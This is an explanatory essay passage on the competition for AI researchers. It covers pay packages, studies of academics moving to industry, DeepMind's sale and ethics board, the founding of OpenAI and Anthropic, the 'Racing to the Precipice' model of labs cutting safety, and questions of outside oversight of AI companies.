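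Companies also expect far larger profits than they did in 2012. OpenAI is still losing money, but Ingham reports that it has been seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, one ten-thousandth of the company is worth $140 million. If its directors think a researcher will improve its prospects by even that much, a nine-figure pay package can be reasonable, and the company can pay in shares instead of cash.

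The cost of computing has a similar effect. OpenAI's 2016 tax return lists $2.33 million for cloud computing, a third of what the lab spent on staff. A researcher who found a way to do the same work with 5% less computing would have saved the lab about $116,000, much less than a good salary. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing, the same improvement saves $50 million, hundreds of times as much, even if the researcher is no more skilled.

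None of this would raise pay much if there were only one employer. A company will pay no more than a researcher is worth to it, and how much it has to pay within that limit depends on the next-best offer, as it did in the Lake Tahoe auction. By 2025 Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic could all make very large offers.

Companies compete hardest for a handful of people, and reporters hear mostly about the largest offers, so the reported packages are a poor guide to what most researchers earn. Deitke's $62.5 million a year is roughly twenty times the average cost of an employee at OpenAI's British subsidiary. Even that average comes from one of the industry's best-paying companies, and about two-thirds of it is share awards.

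## Where researchers went, and why it worries people in AI safety and governance

Several research groups have used publication records and online CVs, which cover the careers of thousands of AI researchers, to measure the brain drain from universities to companies. People in AI safety and governance also worry about this movement, but they disagree about whether it is more dangerous for a few companies to hold most of the expertise or for many companies to compete.

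### Researchers who moved to companies

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) traced researchers' careers through the affiliations listed on 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020. They dated a researcher's move to industry to the first year in which most of that person's papers listed a company. Of the roughly 60,700 researchers they could follow for at least five years, 89% had published only from universities and other public institutions, 3% had published only from companies, and 8% had moved from academia to industry.

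Papers by academics who left had about three times as many citations, on average, as papers by those who stayed. In any given year, academics who had published on deep learning were about 76% more likely to leave than those who had not. The gap shrank to about 19% when Jurowetzki and colleagues controlled for citations, output and collaborators. Much of the apparent demand for deep-learning researchers was therefore demand for highly cited researchers, many of whom worked on deep learning.

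The group then matched each researcher who moved with a similar one who stayed and compared their citations over time. Those who moved gained about eight percentage points in the yearly citation ranking, then lost about 0.7 points a year, so the advantage lasted roughly a decade. Researchers who stop publishing when they join a company disappear from these data, so the study probably undercounts moves and overstates how visible researchers' work remains after they move.

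A larger follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), is less favorable to companies. It covers 143,000 researchers, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), and their work tended to become less novel and less influential after a move. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, cite a 2025 paper's finding that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to join a company the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in both experience and citations, and the ratio doesn't show how many people left.

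### Professors who left, and their students

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn for AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. They found 211, of whom 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded start-ups. Seventy of the 211 kept a university post, as Hinton and LeCun did. One left in 2004, compared with 40 in each of 2017 and 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. The true total is probably higher, because the LinkedIn sample covered only 71% of the AI professors at four universities that were checked.

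Gofman and Jin tested whether these departures harmed students by comparing 84 universities over nine graduating years, controlling for lasting differences between universities and for changes that affected all of them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the loss of tenured AI professors four to six years before graduation was associated with nearly 5% fewer graduates founding AI start-ups. The graduates who founded one raised 20% less early funding, or about $1.66 million less.

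A university in decline might lose both its professors and its most promising students, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the departures caused the fall. Gofman and Jin's best evidence that they did is that the effect was strongest when the professors left before the students arrived, and so never taught them. A general decline should also have hurt start-ups in other areas of information technology, but those showed no effect. Local economic trouble is an unlikely cause, because 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university. The affected universities also kept attracting PhD students who won prestigious fellowships, which is evidence against a fall in student quality.

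Gofman and Jin conclude that students lost specialist teaching. This is plausible, though the fellowships are weak evidence about undergraduates and master's students. The effect on the number of founders is also small in absolute terms. The average university in the sample produced 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5% fall means one fewer founder every 30 years.

### Industry's share of people and results

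About 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to industry, according to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025), which cites work by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. The share was 21% in 2004. Industry's contribution to research results has also grown.

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences, counting any with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
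| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

University researchers still write most of the papers, but companies build nearly all the largest models. Houssard examined about 9,250 papers with published code and also found that purely academic studies dominate the literature. Teams that mixed academic and company researchers had more success with both papers and code, but the questions they chose were closer to industry's.

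Industry produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). But the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new PhDs took jobs in academia, according to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026). Still, *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) describes companies offering new graduates high six-figure and even seven-figure salaries. These accounts can both be true if companies compete for the best few graduates while the total number of graduates grows.

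None of this work isolates the effect of the DNNresearch auction. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* presents Hinton's sale of the company to Google as the start of AI research's shift towards large technology companies. But according to Stanford's AI Index, about 41% of new AI PhDs were already going into industry in 2011, the year before the auction, nearly double the share in 2004. Most of the professors' departures came several years after the auction.

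Computing power and data also drew researchers to companies. By 2021 the average industry model for recognising images was 29 times the size of the average academic one. In *The Future of Computing Research*, Boules, Douglas and colleagues (2016) noted that companies were hiring entire research groups, and that academics could not use most of the data and computing systems companies had built. The gap in resources has since grown much wider. Sanders and Schneier put the 2025 AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion. A researcher who wanted to train the largest models would have had good reason to leave a university even if nobody had bid for Hinton's company.

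### DeepMind's ethics board and the founding of OpenAI

DeepMind's founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can. They also feared what a single owner might do with it. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that they set two conditions when they sold the company. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI. Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but refused the conditions.

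Metz and colleagues also connect DeepMind's sale to the auction. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best protection against misuse. By their account, the bidding for Hinton's company showed him how determined the large companies were to buy researchers, and he decided he had to sell. Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012, about a year before the date other reports give for Facebook's talks. This account is the best evidence that the auction changed what a rival did, although it does not quote Hassabis on the point. Metz and colleagues also report that Microsoft rejoined the bidding at $37 million, whereas Metz had earlier written that it left for good at about $22 million, so Microsoft may have known more about the price than his earlier account implied.

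The ethics board held its first meeting on 14 August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. By most later accounts it never met again. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence, and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. In 2025 Google removed from its published principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons. The founders had obtained their conditions when several buyers wanted the company, but they had much less power to enforce them after the sale.

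Musk had invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology, but lost his influence when Google bought the company. In July 2015 he quarrelled with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, who said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. Musk thought this would destroy humanity. A few weeks later he had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI as a non-profit counterweight to Google. To lead its research, OpenAI recruited Sutskever from Google, which had gained him and two other researchers in the Lake Tahoe auction.

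OpenAI soon needed more money than donations could supply. In late 2017, Musk tried to take control of the lab and merge it with his car company, Tesla. When the others resisted, he left. Altman and OpenAI then created a for-profit company, and Microsoft became its main backer in a deal that closed in 2019. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on large language models, thought the deal made the lab too commercial. He and others failed to persuade the board to remove Altman, and in 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic. Anthropic later accepted $2 billion from Google and $4 billion from Amazon.

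OpenAI kept Google from employing all the leading researchers. But twice, people who distrusted an existing lab responded by founding another. Each new lab added to the competition and came to depend on large companies for money and computing power.

### When more competitors mean more danger

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013) studied this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is an 80% chance that its AI is safe and a 20% chance of disaster for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team dislikes a rival's victory. At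 full enmity, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. At full enmity, the second team has nothing to lose by cutting its safety to zero. If the leader wants to win, it can keep its safety no higher than 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If each team minds losing only half as much, the second team will not cut its safety that far. The leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

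A team with no rivals would take every precaution. Extra teams reduce the leader's advantage. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead over the next is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. At full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average risk of disaster from 67% to 83%. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, so that skill matters more than cutting corners, the risk is lower but still rises from 23% to 45%.

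Information can also increase the danger. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut back on safety, and may be less careful than a team that knows nothing. Researchers who move between labs carry some of this knowledge, so competition for staff could make the race more dangerous even when the number of labs stays the same.

The model makes strong assumptions, including that there is a single winner and that safety measures always slow a team down. A company selling AI to the public may lose customers after an accident, which gives it a reason for caution that the model omits. Still, Hinton has described events at Google in similar terms. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that Google had long had chatbots and had behaved responsibly by not releasing them, but that "you can only do that when you're the leader". He thought Google had no choice once OpenAI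 had given ChatGPT to Microsoft. In his later interview with Mitchell, Hinton suggested a less noble motive for the delay, that Google did not want to damage its search business, but added that he had no inside information.

Reducing the number of competitors has its own dangers. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns of the usual harms of monopoly, including higher costs for consumers and less competition in research. An AI powerful enough for the racing model to apply would also give its owner political power, which was the fear behind both DeepMind's ethics board and OpenAI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model counts any safe victory as a success for the winner and leaves out what the winner does next.

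A government can at least reach agreements more easily and quickly with a few AI developers than with hundreds. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord containing commitments on AI. On 3 December it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. But the commitments are voluntary, and the six companies do not include Baidu, the last rival bidder for Hinton's team, or any other Chinese company.

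### Who can check the companies' work?

Auditors and regulators need experts who do not depend on the companies they judge. Jurowetzki and colleagues begin their study with Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics. Google dismissed her in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though the company said she had resigned. Nearly 7,000 people, including 2,695 Google employees, signed a letter supporting her, but she did not return.

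Gebru's earlier work, however, shows that company researchers can criticise their employers' products. In 2018, while working at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini, an academic, published a study that found racial and gender bias in commercial face-recognition systems, including Microsoft's. But company researchers depend on managers to allow such criticism. Outside experts may know too little to judge some systems. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their most resource-intensive ones.

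Companies also pay for research outside their own labs. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) links such funding to more citations but also greater insularity. When accused of harming universities, Google has pointed to the more than $250 million it has given to academic research since 2005 and to the many professors who have worked at Google and then returned to universities, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute. That sum, spread over more than a decade, is less than six times what Google paid for DNNresearch. The returning professors may matter more than the money, since they bring back knowledge that universities cannot get from published papers.

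Employees can pressure a company because they are hard to replace. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. But staff do not always use their power to promote caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, of which Sutskever was a member, removed Altman because it no longer trusted him. Investors objected, employees threatened to leave too, and within five days the board agreed to his return.

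### Leaving or staying

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He told Lazarus that technical work was getting harder for him and that his praise for Google would be more credible if he no longer worked there. He also wanted to avoid the self-censorship that he thought inevitable in any organisation, even one that did not tell its staff what to say. He had been shocked that one of Google's language models could explain why a joke was funny, and he had come to think that digital intelligence might be better than human intelligence. Copies of a neural network can train on different data and then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connections, which people cannot do.

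In October 2026 Bengio went further and urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. One argument for staying is that the work would continue without them. Hinton told Lazarus that Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was quite concerned about the risks but did not think OpenAI could solve the problems by stopping its research. Sutskever left a year later and co-founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

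When a cautious researcher leaves, the company loses a skilled employee and someone who argues for caution. If it can easily replace the skills, it will work just as fast and may take less care. The argument for leaving is therefore strongest for the few people whose experience makes frontier models more capable, who are also the people companies pay most. It is weaker for those who test models for dangerous behaviour, because their leaving may not slow the company down and they would lose access to the systems they study.

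Hinton has suggested a way to do some of this work outside the companies. He told Mitchell that countries should set up research institutes with access to each country's most advanced AI, to find out how to make it care more about people than about itself. Each country would keep secret how it makes AI smarter but share what it learned about safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war. This would work only if safety methods reveal little about how to build more capable systems, which Hinton believes but has not shown. The institutes would also have to recruit people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies.
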